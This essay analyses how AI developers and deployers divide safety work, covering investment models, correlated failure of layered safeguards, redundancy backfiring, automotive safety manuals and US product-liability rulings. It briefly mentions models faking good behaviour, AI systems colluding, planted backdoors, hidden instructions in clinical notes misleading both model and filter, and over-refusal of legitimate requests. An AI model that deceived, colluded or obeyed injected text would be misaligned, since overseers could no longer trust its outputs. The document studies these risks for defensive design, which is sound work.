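The deployer moves last, so it can break a promise after the developer has invested. Suppose that both promise to invest 0.50, and the developer does so. The deployer can then earn 0.25 by keeping its promise, or 0.3125 by adding only 0.25. Breaking the promise leaves the developer with 0.125, less than it had at the start. The developer can foresee this, so it never makes the larger investment. Floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the deployer prevent this by ruling out the broken promise. Laufer and colleagues describe such rules as a commitment device, and note that both companies would be willing to pay for one.

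They also proved that setting both floors slightly above what the companies do voluntarily can benefit both companies in a wide range of cases. The proof does not cover products for which safety work makes performance far cheaper, because the market may already reward enough joint investment in those cases.

A strong floor on the deployer alone also raises safety to 1 in the example, but it gives the developer a payoff of 0.414 and the deployer 0. The argument for regulating both companies is therefore partly about how to divide the cost. It is also weaker if the companies can write a better contract. A developer that could write a safety level into its contract, and check that the deployer met it, would need a regulator much less. Laufer and colleagues allow only a proportional split of revenue, and acknowledge that other contracts might give different results.

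### Competing deployers and negotiated fees

Laufer and colleagues left open what happens when deployers compete. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses one developer that supplies several rival deployers, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

The developer again moves first, choosing how much safety training to give the model. Each deployer then negotiates a fee with the developer, adds safety training of its own, and competes for customers. In the main version, only deployers are penalized for accidents, through fines or lost reputation. The developer still has a reason to invest in safety, because it can charge more for a safer model.

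Tsoy measures safety investment in training examples. Let n be the number the developer uses. They are less relevant to a particular deployer's work than the deployer's own, so they count as only n^ρ examples, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The deployer adds

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here, λ is the price of an example to the deployer, and A is how strongly the deployer's profit responds to its costs. b is the extra cost that accidents impose on a poorly trained model, and β is how quickly training reduces that cost. Each new example prevents less harm than the one before, and k_m is the number of examples beyond which another would cost more than it saves. The deployer wants to reach this total regardless of who supplies the training.

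Suppose that k_m is 100 and ρ is one half, so the developer's examples count as the square root of their number. If the developer uses 625 examples, they count as 25 for each deployer, which adds 75 of its own. If the developer uses 2,500, they count as 50, and each deployer adds 50. If the developer uses 10,000, deployers add nothing.

In this model, crowding out is complete: when the developer does more safety work, deployers cut their own by exactly what the extra work is worth to them. Total safety stays at 100 until the developer's contribution alone exceeds 100, and then it rises. A developer can therefore rely on its deployers without losing any safety, as long as they are still adding something.

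### Why the developer may still invest too little

The developer's training helps every deployer, whereas a deployer's training helps only that deployer. Suppose there are 100 deployers and a training example costs 1, whoever buys it. The industry as a whole then does best if the developer uses 2,500 examples, because any further example would cost more than it saves all the deployers combined.

The developer doesn't receive all of those savings, because it has to negotiate its fees after it has paid for the training, and the deployers keep part of the benefit. If it captures half through a flat subscription, it pays for only 625 examples. Each deployer then buys 75, and the industry pays for about 8,100 in total. If the developer paid for 2,500, each deployer would buy 50, and the total would be about 7,500. Final safety is the same in both cases, so the developer's underinvestment wastes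 money but doesn't reduce safety.

The deployers would gain as a group by paying the developer to do more safety training, but each negotiates separately, and no deployer's fee reflects what the training is worth to the others. This is the free riding described in the previous section.

When the developer does so much that deployers add nothing, underinvestment by the developer can reduce safety because nobody makes up the shortfall. Tsoy found that the developer invests more under a flat subscription than under a charge for each unit of text. Charging per unit discourages deployers from using the model and so reduces the gains to be shared.

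Competition leads deployers to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits. A deployer that reduces its accident costs can win customers from its rivals, so it gains more than the industry does. With ten deployers selling fairly similar products (γ = 0.5 in Tsoy's notation, where 0 means unrelated and 1 identical), a given saving is worth four times as much to the deployer as to the whole industry. But adding competitors doesn't reliably make products safer. Each deployer then sells less and gains less from reducing its costs, so k_m falls.

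The model also implies that a rule aimed at developers may not make products safer. If a law made the developer in the example use 2,500 training examples instead of 625, deployers would cut back and products would be no safer, though the industry would save money. Only a requirement above 10,000 examples would improve safety. In Laufer and colleagues' example, by contrast, doubling the developer's investment from 0.25 to 0.50 raises final safety by the full 0.25.

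Moving liability has even less effect. In an extension of the model, the law shifts part of the cost of accidents from deployers to the developer, but investment and profits stay the same because the developer recovers its new costs through higher fees. Increasing total liability usually raises investment, though it can lower it if more training would not prevent most of the accidents. These results depend on the two companies negotiating the deployer's safety work along with the fee, and on both being able to pay. The small deployer from the previous section does not meet the second condition, because it has $1m and a possible loss of $100m.

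A deployer that uses an open-weight model without paying the developer gets none of the safety training that fees would have financed. Tsoy calculates that the deployer then buys the full amount of safety, k_m, itself. Total safety therefore never exceeds k_m, whereas it could if a developer with many paying customers had invested heavily. The calculation covers only businesses that lose money from accidents, not people who download a model to misuse it.

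### Why only one of the models produces backfiring

Tsoy found that a minimum standard never lowers safety investment, whether it applies to the developer or to deployers. A minimum for deployers has no effect if it is at or below k_m, and a higher one raises total investment unless it is so strict that companies give up on the technology. Tsoy's explanation for the disagreement with Laufer and colleagues is that they used simplified quadratic costs and did not model competition or negotiation directly.

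Either of two differences is enough to prevent backfiring, as long as deployers add some safety of their own. Competition, another difference, doesn't seem to matter, since the same reasoning works with a single deployer.

The analyses differ partly in how a deployer responds to a less safe model when no rule applies. Tsoy's deployer brings total safety back up to k_m, so a floor below k_m never forces it to do more than it would have done anyway and gives the developer nothing new to exploit. Laufer and colleagues' deployer adds its usual 0.25 to whatever it receives. A floor of 0.49 forces it to add more if the developer cuts back, which the developer can exploit.

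The other difference is when the companies settle the price. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix the revenue share before anyone invests, and the simulated negotiations also take place at that stage. A developer that then leaves more work to the deployer keeps the savings. In Tsoy's model, the developer negotiates after investing, so the deployer can point to the extra work and demand a lower fee.

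A change in timing alone would remove the effect from Laufer and colleagues' example. Suppose the companies agree on a flat fee after the developer has invested, and the fee splits the remaining gains equally. Without a rule, the developer invests 0.25 and final safety is 0.75, because the deployer now keeps all the revenue from any safety it adds. If a law sets the deployer's floor at 0.74, a developer that invests nothing has a payoff of only 0.096, because it pays for half of the deployer's extra costs through a lower fee. It gets 0.1875 by investing 0.25 as before, so the floor does no harm.

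The disagreement depends on two factual questions: whether deployers make up for weaknesses in the model without being told to, and whether they can charge the developer for doing so. Deployers could plausibly make up fully for errors they can see. A firm whose clinical summaries keep giving wrong doses will probably work on the problem until its customers stop complaining. It is much less plausible that deployers will make up for hidden weaknesses, such as the planted backdoor described earlier, because a deployer can't add training to fix a flaw it hasn't found.

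A large software company may well negotiate fees with its developer, but a developer with thousands of customers cannot negotiate with each of them. A start-up that pays the list price gets no discount for extra safety work. It can switch to another developer, which gives it some protection, though less than deployers have in Tsoy's model. Backfiring therefore seems most likely where deployers are small and the weaknesses are hard to see.

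### What both models leave out

In both models, companies care about harm only when it costs them money. If customers pay little for the safety of outsiders such as patients, companies provide little of it voluntarily. Laufer and colleagues' finding that a low safety floor can backfire then matters less in practice, because almost any floor would be above the existing level. But the developer may still leave nearly all the safety work to the deployer.

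In an appendix, Tsoy includes direct harm to consumers in a broader measure of welfare. More safety training reduces accidents per use, but it also makes the product cheaper to supply. People therefore use it more, and accidents that training can't prevent become more common. The companies don't pay for this harm, so it doesn't change their decisions.

The models also leave out catastrophic harm. Tsoy explicitly limits the analysis to less serious errors, whose number rises in proportion to use and falls smoothly with more training. A single event that kills many people doesn't follow that pattern, and past accidents may give companies little warning of it. Laufer and colleagues' model represents safety as one number and doesn't estimate how much harm results from a given level, so the fall from 0.50 to 0.49 could be trivial or very serious.

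Both models also leave out the harmful users, discussed in the previous section, who look for the least protected deployer. And both assume that deployers can't make an AI model less safe. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that further training sometimes weakens an AI model's safeguards, especially when its weights are open, but they leave the problem for later research. In such cases, the developer's safety work may be lost before the deployer can build on it.

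Finally, both models assume that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. This matters because a developer that cuts its safety spending is relying on someone to make the deployer comply. In the example with a floor of 0.49, a deployer that receives a model with no safety investment earns 0.0049 if it complies, but 0.0625 if it adds only its usual 0.25 and isn't caught.

If the developer thinks there is an even chance that the deployer will ignore the floor and get away with it, its best choice is to halve its investment to 0.125. Final safety is then 0.49 if the deployer complies and 0.375 if it doesn't. The average, about 0.43, is lower than with no rule or with the same rule perfectly enforced. But the developer's expected payoff is 0.20, compared with 0.1875 if it had not cut its investment. It gains from making at least a small cut whenever it thinks the chance of compliance is above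 8%, so it can profit from relying on a deployer that it thinks will probably break the rule.

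## Reliability theory: what an extra layer of defence adds

In both game-theory models, the developer and the deployer each add to a total amount of safety. Safeguards that block harmful requests combine differently, because a request does harm only if it gets past all of them. Defence in depth, the practice of layering safeguards, relies on this. A deployer's filter adds protection only if it catches harmful requests that the developer's trained refusals miss, and this can't be worked out from separate error rates for the refusals and the filter.

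### The multiplication rule

Suppose a model and a deployer's filter each fail to stop 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, the filter still misses 10% of the requests that get past the model, so 1% of harmful requests get past both. A third independent layer with the same failure rate would reduce this to 0.1%.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that they all fail is one in ten billion. But if they always fail together, the chance is 10%, ten times that of the single technique.

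Extra layers reduce misses but increase false alarms, because a single layer is enough to block a request, as Yang (2026) points out in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. If the model and the filter each independently refuse 5% of legitimate requests, together they refuse 9.75%. At that rate, the clinical-notes tool would refuse almost one in ten of a doctor's legitimate requests for a summary.

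### What a shared cause does

Now suppose that 5% of harmful requests defeat both safeguards outright, perhaps because neither works well in the language of the request. Each safeguard still misses 10% of harmful requests overall, so each misses 5 of the other 95 in every hundred, or about 5.3% of them. If these failures are independent, both safeguards miss another 0.3% of all harmful requests. In total, about 5.3% of harmful requests get past both, over five times what the multiplication rule predicts.

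| Number of safeguards, each missing 10% | All miss, if failures are independent | All miss, if 5% of requests defeat every safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |

No number of further layers with the same weakness can bring the last column below 5%.

A developer that relies on the filter is counting on it to stop the model's own failures. The filter stops 90% of them if failures are independent, but only 47% with the shared cause. The shared cause also reduces what the model's refusals add when the filter is already in place. They cut misses by 9 percentage points in the independent case, but by only 4.7 with the shared cause. Correlated failure is therefore a poor argument for having the developer duplicate what deployers do, and a better one for spending the money on a different kind of safeguard.

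Safeguards can fail together even without a single cause that defeats both, because some requests are harder than others. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula for this that comes from older research on software faults. Applied to two safeguards with average miss rates a and b, it is

chance that both miss = a × b + cov(a, b)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when requests that are hard for one safeguard tend to be hard for the other. Suppose each safeguard misses 2% of an easy half of requests and 18% of a hard half. Each still misses 10% on average, but both miss 1.64% of requests, compared with 1% if they were independent. If the half that is hard for the model is easy for the filter, and vice versa, both miss only 0.36%, so two safeguards with opposite weaknesses can do better than independent ones.

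The case for relying on a deployer's safeguard is stronger when the safeguard uses information that the model lacks. For example, a stolen password may defeat a hospital's identity check, and clever wording may defeat a model's trained refusal, but neither method works against the other safeguard.

Independent work doesn't guarantee independent failures. Ghanem cites a classic experiment by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson, who compared 27 programs that people had written separately from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two studies in 2026 found the same with programs written by AI models. In one of them, combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement expected from independent failures.

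### Whether alignment techniques fail independently

Dung and Mai asked how far this problem affects alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make AI systems behave as intended. They chose seven techniques:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the higher-rated ones
- the same method with an AI system giving the feedback
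- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model
- debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge
- representation engineering, which alters the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems and uses the results to train a stronger one.

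They then listed seven conditions that might make a technique fail and argued case by case whether each technique was vulnerable. They ran no experiments. The table counts the techniques listed as vulnerable in their summary and leaves out those they marked as unclear.

| Condition | Vulnerable techniques, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Developers won't or can't pay the technique's cost in money or performance | 2 |
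| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | 4 |
| AI systems collude with each other | 3 |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour elsewhere | 4 |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | 4 |
| Models carry over lessons from alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways | 6 |

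Both kinds of feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, the three techniques that are cheapest to add to current training, share almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these alone carries high risk. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few of the same weaknesses but cost much more. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well, and the last condition in the table is the only one under which both fail.

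Dung and Mai acknowledge that their analysis is exploratory, and some of the counts are debatable. For example, they list iterated amplification as free of the problems with faked behaviour and collusion in their summary, but treat both as possible in their discussion. The number of shared conditions also doesn't measure correlation, because two techniques might share six conditions that almost never arise, or one that arises constantly. The table therefore can't provide a figure like the 5% in the earlier example.

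Dung and Mai left out monitoring and other controls around the model, but consider them promising additions because they differ so much from training. On that view, a deployer's monitoring could be worth more than another training technique from the developer. The advantage shrinks if the monitor is an AI model that a developer trained with the same techniques.

### What links a developer's safeguards to a deployer's

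Safeguards run by separate companies are not necessarily independent. Ghanem argues that two organisations with different staff, managers and owners can still have the same blind spots if they license the same model or train on the same public data. He is writing about AI systems that write, defend and test software, but his reasoning also applies to a developer's refusals and a deployer's filter. The table applies several of his categories to the notes tool.

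| What the safeguards share | How both could fail | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | The filter accepts a wrong dose for the same reason that the model wrote it | A fixed rule that compares the doses in the note and the summary |
| Training data | Both know little about a rare drug | A maintained drug database |
| Instructions and software | One hidden instruction in a note misleads both | A check that does not treat the note's text as instructions |
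| Definition of a good summary | Both accept a summary that omits an allergy, because nobody required it | A clinician who reviews the requirements |

Using the developer's own model, or a closely related one, as the filter is the most obvious way to create correlated failure. It is also convenient, since the notes firm already pays for access. Ghanem cites evidence that models used as judges favour their own answers and those of similar models. Using another supplier's model helps, but perhaps less than a buyer would hope, because suppliers train on overlapping public data. Ghanem also cites a finding that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

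A fixed rule avoids many of these problems. Yang found that AI judges checking the actions of AI agents missed far more together than multiplying their individual miss rates would predict, while a judge paired with a set of fixed rules came close to the prediction. But nobody in that test adapted attacks to the safeguards, and a person who knows the rules can write an attack that doesn't trigger them. Rules also cover only what their writers thought to include, so a dose checker won't detect that a summary has reversed a diagnosis.

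The notes firm could easily overlook language as a shared cause of failure. Darapaneni, K and D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, warn that filters on a model's inputs and outputs can both fail in the same language, so multiplying miss rates measured in English understates the risk in India. They also treat a supplier's model update as a reason to repeat the safety checks. After an update, a filter may start to fail in the same cases as the model, even though the deployer has changed nothing.

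The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to fix by adding technology. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *DIBs on Nuclear Power Plant Safety* gives the example of a man whose several clock radios won't wake him after a power cut, so he adds a wind-up clock and a battery-powered phone. None of these helps if he sets them all for 7pm instead of 7am. A developer and a deployer have the same problem if they both test against the same poor definition of a safe summary.

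### Sagan's three ways that redundancy can backfire

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that an extra layer of defence can even make a system less safe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that adding them might increase the risk. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces his three main reasons: common causes, shirking and overcompensation.

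An extra component can cause the others to fail. Sagan's example is a jet engine that catches fire and destroys the others, which he assumed would happen in 40% of engine failures. Suppose, unrealistically, that each engine has a 10% chance of failing and that the aircraft can fly on one. The chance of losing the aircraft is then 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. The risk rises with the third engine because it adds more danger from fire than it removes as a spare.

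A deployer's safeguard can create new dangers. For example, monitoring that keeps every prompt gives thieves a new store of patient data to steal. Retraining a model to be more careful with medical questions may weaken its refusals on other topics.

Sagan calls free riding "shirking". Unlike spare engines, people and companies can shirk because they know about each other. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suggests that shirking is part of the reason more than 100 reviewers missed a fault in NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently crashed because switches were installed upside down.

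Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the strength of this effect matters a great deal and that nobody had public data on it. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force's overall effectiveness peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force reaches about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, it approaches 100%. Bunn recommended measuring the effect in mock attacks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common causes. However, a simulation can't show how much real guards shirk.

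A similar calculation shows how much shirking would make a deployer's filter counterproductive. Suppose the model alone misses 10% of harmful requests. The deployer then adds a filter, and both companies relax until the model and the filter each miss the same share. If their failures are independent and both check every request, together they miss more than the original 10% only when each misses more than about 32%, over three times the model's original rate.

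When some requests don't pass through a filter, a much smaller drop in the developer's effort can cancel the filters' benefit. Suppose a careful developer's model misses 10% of harmful requests, and deployers' filters also miss 10%. Expecting the filters to help, the developer lets the model's miss rate double to 20%. If the filters cover 80% of requests, 5.6% of harmful requests succeed, which is still better than the 10% that would succeed with a careful developer and no filters. If they cover only 30%, 14.6% succeed. This is worse than having no filters, because the developer relaxed for all users while the filters protected only some. In this example, the filters reduce the number of successful harmful requests only if they cover more than about 56% of requests.

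Overcompensation means taking greater risks because the system seems safer. Sagan applied this to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986 after cold weakened two rubber seals in a rocket booster and both failed. NASA regarded one seal as a backup for the other. On the night before the launch, four managers at the booster's manufacturer supported a delay, then changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup. Other accounts of the decision emphasise pressure to launch or NASA's habit of accepting familiar risks, so the case isn't a clear test of Sagan's theory.

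A developer overcompensates if it releases a model with more dangerous abilities because it expects deployers to have filters. A deployer can do the same, for instance by letting the notes tool fill in prescriptions because the underlying model did well in safety tests. Overcompensation differs from crowding out because it can happen without either company cutting its safety spending, so a regulator who looked only at safety budgets would miss it.

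Norman adds that conscientious workers defeat safeguards that stop them from doing their jobs. They prop open locked doors and write down complicated passwords. If the notes tool refuses to summarise a note about an overdose, a busy doctor may paste it into an ordinary chatbot that lacks the firm's filters and error checks.

*Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that redundancy and protection systems are among the least effective and most expensive ways to design for safety, and that removing a hazard usually works better. For AI, this favours some developer measures over anything a deployer can add. A model that never learned how to build a biological weapon can't give out that information if a deployer's filter fails. But this approach suits only information that legitimate users can do without.

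### How carmakers write their reliance down

Car parts suppliers have long had to design parts, such as microcontrollers and software, without knowing what vehicle they will be used in. The international standard ISO 26262 covers the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, and one of its guidelines, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012), has a chapter on this kind of part, known as a "safety element out of context".

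The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, explains the procedure. The supplier guesses which safety requirements the part will have to meet and designs it to meet them. It lists these requirements in a safety manual, along with its assumptions of use, which are the conditions the buyer has to provide. The supplier has to show that the part meets the assumed requirements, but its assurance holds only if the buyer provides the conditions in the manual.

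The integrator, the company that builds the part into a larger system, must then check that the assumed requirements match its own system's and that the assumptions of use hold. If they don't, it must add other safety measures or choose another part. It must also follow the manual and justify any departure from it. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* makes the integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling every assumption. Renesas, another chipmaker, describes assumptions about protection elsewhere in the vehicle, such as checks that messages between components arrive intact. It starts an impact analysis when an assumption doesn't fit.

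Those who rely on others in this way can still take precautions of their own. ZVEI gives the example of software that locks a steering column when a car is parked. If the speed signal from another component wrongly reads zero, the software could lock the wheel while the car is moving. The engineers therefore require a highly reliable signal from the rest of the car and also make the software check the signal before it acts.

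### An assumptions list for the notes tool

The developer of the model behind the notes tool could write a similar manual. It might promise, say, that the model preserves every drug name and dose in 99.9% of test notes, provided that certain assumptions hold. An illustrative list could look like this:

| The developer assumes that | The notes firm could check this by | If it is false, the firm should |
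|---|---|---|
| The tool summarises notes and does not recommend treatment | Reviewing the product's features | Test the new use separately or remove it |
| Notes resemble the test notes in language, length and specialty | Sampling customers' notes | Test the unfamiliar kinds or exclude them |
| A clinician compares every summary with its note before using it | Planting errors and counting how many clinicians catch | Add another check or withhold the summaries |
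| Something other than the same model family checks drugs and doses | Giving the checker summaries with known errors | Replace the checker |
| The model is the version that the developer tested | Comparing version numbers and looking for later training | Repeat the safety tests |
| Only hospital staff can use the tool | Auditing accounts and attempting to get in from outside | Close the gap before continuing |

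The third assumption does not fit the arrangement described earlier, in which a clinician checks a sample of summaries each week. Sampling can show how often the tool makes mistakes, but it leaves most of them uncorrected. A developer that had heard only that "clinicians review the output" could have cut its medical testing because it assumed a much stronger check than the firm performs.

The fourth assumption concerns correlated failure, which a contract requiring only "appropriate filters" would not cover. Car suppliers examine this too. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) lists a dependent-failure analysis among the documents that should accompany a part.

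A written list of a deployer's duties makes it clearer what the developer is entitled to expect, but it doesn't make the deployer more likely to carry them out. ZVEI warns that buyers can easily overlook the work that the manual requires of them. A developer that wants to predict its deployers' behaviour would need to see the results of their checks, such as the share of planted errors that clinicians caught.

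### Where the comparison with cars fails

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, not how well a system performs when it is working normally. That distinction is hard to apply to a language model, which normally produces plausible text that is occasionally wrong. The notes tool can leave out an allergy without anything having broken. ZVEI tells engineers that software, unlike hardware, doesn't fail with a certain probability; a fault either violates a safety requirement or it doesn't. But for a language model, the developer can often give only a failure rate, measured on notes that may differ from the clinic's.

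General-purpose models also have many abilities that a deployer doesn't want. The car standard allows a part to have unneeded functions if the integrator can keep them inactive. ZVEI suggests, for example, removing the code or monitoring which functions the program calls. The notes firm doesn't need a model's ability to write malicious software, but that ability isn't in a separate piece of code that the firm could remove. The firm can only instruct the model not to use it and filter the results, and either measure may fail.

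Another difference is that carmakers validate a design before mass production, whereas the developer of a hosted model can change it after the notes firm has finished testing. The assumptions list would therefore also need a promise from the developer to the firm to give notice of changes and keep the old version available while the firm repeats its checks.

The procedure also depends on the integrator wanting the product to be safe and being able to afford the checks. A carmaker usually meets both conditions, but a two-person start-up may lack the money. Someone who downloads an open-weight model to write malware has no interest in satisfying the developer's assumptions, and could use the safety manual to identify which protections to leave out.

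## Court rulings on manufacturers that left safety to the buyer

A safety manual lists the precautions a supplier expects a buyer to take, but it doesn't settle who pays when the buyer fails to take them and somebody gets hurt. American courts have considered this question for decades in cases about machines, vehicles and raw materials. In these cases, an injured person sues the manufacturer, which argues that it reasonably left the precaution to its customer.

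These are mostly product liability cases. Each state makes its own product liability law, so a New Jersey ruling doesn't bind a California court. A manufacturer may be liable for negligence if it did not take reasonable care. It may also be strictly liable for selling a defective product, in which case the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product can be defective because its design lacks a safety device or because it came without an adequate warning. For both defects, though, judges often ask whether the manufacturer acted reasonably, so strict liability rulings also help show what counts as reasonable care.

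### A punch press without a guard

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Bexiga v. Havir Mfg. Corp.* (1972) concerned John Bexiga Jr., a high-school student who worked nights in a factory. One evening in June 1966, his foreman put him on a punch press he had never used before. He placed metal discs in it by hand, roughly one every ten seconds, and pressed a foot pedal to bring down the ram that punched them. After about 270 discs, he reached in to straighten one while his foot was on the pedal. The ram crushed his right hand, and he lost fingers.

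Havir had sold the press with nothing to protect the operator's hands. By trade custom, the buyer was supposed to add safety devices, and a state law required factory owners to guard their presses. An intermediate appeals court therefore concluded that Havir had no reason to believe anyone would use the press without adding protection, and it rejected the family's claim.

The family's expert, a mechanical engineer, accepted that this was the custom but testified that buyers "almost never" provided the devices. He said Havir itself could have fitted two buttons, far enough apart that the operator would need both hands to start the machine. Manufacturers already fitted such buttons to large presses. A gate in front of the ram would have obstructed some jobs, such as punching holes in a long pipe, but the buttons suited every normal use.

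The state's Supreme Court overturned the dismissal and ordered a new trial. According to Casebriefs' *Bexiga v. Havir Mfg. Corp*, a summary for law students, the court's main reason was that safety devices should not be left to the buyer's "haphazard conduct". The court held that only requiring manufacturers to fit them where feasible would ensure that every machine had one. It left a jury to decide whether Havir was liable, but ruled that expecting the buyer to add a guard was no defence.

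The custom and the statute arguably entitled Havir to expect the buyer to install a guard. But if the engineer was right, Havir could not reasonably have predicted that the buyer would do so. The intermediate court found the entitlement sufficient, but the Supreme Court did not.

### Products that another company finishes

Ford won a similar case six years later. Jesus Garcia Verge collected garbage on St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands. In February 1973 he was standing behind a garbage truck when its driver reversed without warning, pinned him against a garbage can and broke his leg. A jury awarded him $75,000 against Ford because the truck had no reversing buzzer. The federal Third Circuit overturned the verdict in *Verge v. Ford Motor Co* (Higginbotham, 1978).

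Ford had made only the cab and chassis. Another company, Leach, had cut several feet off the chassis and attached a garbage compactor. Higginbotham accepted the jury's finding that the finished truck was defective, so he had to decide which company should have fitted the buzzer. He considered three factors: the stage at which the trade usually fits the device, which company knows most about the hazard, and the stage at which fitting it is most practical.

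There was too little evidence of custom to use. Leach clearly had more expertise, because it had worked on garbage trucks since 1932 and nothing showed that Ford had ever fitted such a buzzer. Practicality also favoured Ford. Other companies could turn the same chassis into a flatbed truck, which would have a clear view behind and not need a buzzer, and nothing showed that Ford could feasibly find out which chassis would become garbage trucks. Higginbotham contrasted this with Havir's press, for which a single device would have suited every use.

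Leach's president testified that his company fitted safety devices only when a customer ordered them. That evidence gave Ford little reason to predict that Leach would add a buzzer, yet Ford escaped liability. The three factors identify which company should take a precaution, but that company may not take it.

The component-parts rule protects suppliers in Ford's position more generally. As the California Supreme Court explained in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), a component's supplier is not liable for injuries from the finished product, with two exceptions. The supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the injury, or if the supplier took part in building the component into the product and this made the product defective and caused the injury. The rule exists because suppliers can't reasonably monitor every product their parts might be used in.

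California applies a version of the rule to raw materials sold in bulk. In a case about breast implants, a state appeals court held that the supplier of the silicone owed patients no warning, although it knew how the implant maker was using the silicone. Under the ruling, a supplier has no duty to warn when the material is not inherently dangerous, a sophisticated buyer purchases it in bulk, manufacturing changes it substantially, and the supplier has little to do with creating the finished product.

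New Jersey's highest court returned to the subject after an accident at a Maxwell House coffee plant. A steel tank overflowed and burned an employee, Gerardo Zaza, on 21% of his body. The plans for the plant's system included three devices to prevent this, but Maxwell House had deliberately left them out. One, a valve, was already on site, and an engineer had pointed out the omission. Zaza sued International, which had made the tank for $7,400 to Maxwell House's specifications.

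Justice Garibaldi (1996), writing for the court, excused International, a family business with 15 employees that had sold a metal tank with holes in it. The safety devices could not be fitted at its factory, and it had no experience with the system they belonged to. Garibaldi limited the rule applied against Havir to companies that sell finished products or rebuild machines. She also said that New Jersey courts consider only practicality, not the custom and expertise that Higginbotham had considered.

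A supplier like International can still be liable if it helps substantially with the design of the final product, or if the buyer's specifications are so obviously dangerous that following them would be unreasonable. Garibaldi also distinguished an earlier case, in which a company rebuilt a press knowing that it had no safety devices and that the owner was unlikely to add any. There was no evidence that International knew Maxwell House was unlikely to add safety devices. Three of the seven justices still thought International should have put a warning on the tank, because an owner might foreseeably leave the devices out.

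### Safety devices that the buyer declines

A manufacturer has a different defence when it offers a safety device and the buyer turns it down. In September 1988, a colleague reversed a school bus into Concetta Scarangella, a bus driver, in her employer's yard. The manufacturer had offered a reversing alarm, but the employer had not bought it. According to the New York Court of Appeals' *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999), the employer's president knew about the alarm and thought it too loud for a yard in a residential area, where neighbours were already complaining about noise. He told drivers to be careful and sound the ordinary horn instead.

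The court ruled for the manufacturer. Chief Judge DiFiore, in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc* (2019), restates the conditions for this exception. A product is not defective for lack of an optional safety device if all three hold:

1. The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and actually knows that the device is available.
2. There are normal circumstances of use in which the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the device.
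3. Given the range of possible uses, the buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of doing without the device in the use it has in mind.

The exception can protect a manufacturer even if the buyer's choice turns out badly. The manufacturer in the Scarangella case benefited from it, although DiFiore noted that nothing in the case showed that the driver had sounded the horn, and Scarangella testified that she heard none.

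The buyer must actually know about the device, though. In another New York case, an employer who had bought a truck without a backup alarm testified that he "didn't know" he could have had one, which was enough to leave the first condition in dispute.

The dispute is harder when the buyer supplies the product to somebody else. Elias Fasolas rented a small Bobcat loader from a company called Taylor to clear family land. A nine-foot tree, still rooted, slid past the loader's bucket into the open cab and crushed him. Bobcat sold an optional kit for $800 to $1,000 that included a plastic door, which might have kept the tree out. The loader cost about $22,000. A jury awarded $1 million and assigned half of the fault to Taylor and a quarter each to Bobcat and its distributor.

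An intermediate court held that a manufacturer can never use the exception when it sells to a rental company, because rental companies don't control how customers use the product. New York's highest court disagreed, six to one. DiFiore wrote that a rental company can manage the risk by choosing whom it rents to and for what purpose. Taylor's employees had testified that they asked customers what work they planned to do and refused to rent the loader with a bucket for unsuitable work. Taylor also had money at stake because it was liable to injured customers. The bus company in the earlier case had less to lose, because workers' compensation law shielded it from direct claims by its employees.

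Judge Rivera, who dissented, thought the renter should weigh the risks, since the renter knew what the loader was for and would be sitting in it. But a homeowner who gets a five-minute explanation doesn't know enough to make that judgment, and the rental company can't control what happens after the loader leaves its premises. She also doubted that Taylor had known what it was declining. Its employees testified that they learned about the door only after the accident, and the 20-item checklist that the distributor went through at delivery did not mention it by name. Bobcat knew that Taylor rented to some inexperienced customers and never bought the door. Rivera thought Bobcat could have required Taylor by contract to explain the risks to renters.

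The majority ordered a new trial because the judge had told jurors to decide whether the loader was safe for "the rental market", when they should have considered its intended and reasonably foreseeable uses. The majority did not excuse Bobcat, and DiFiore added that the evidence at the first trial would not have justified a ruling for the company without a jury. A manufacturer that sells to a rental company may therefore try to use the exception but still has to meet the conditions.

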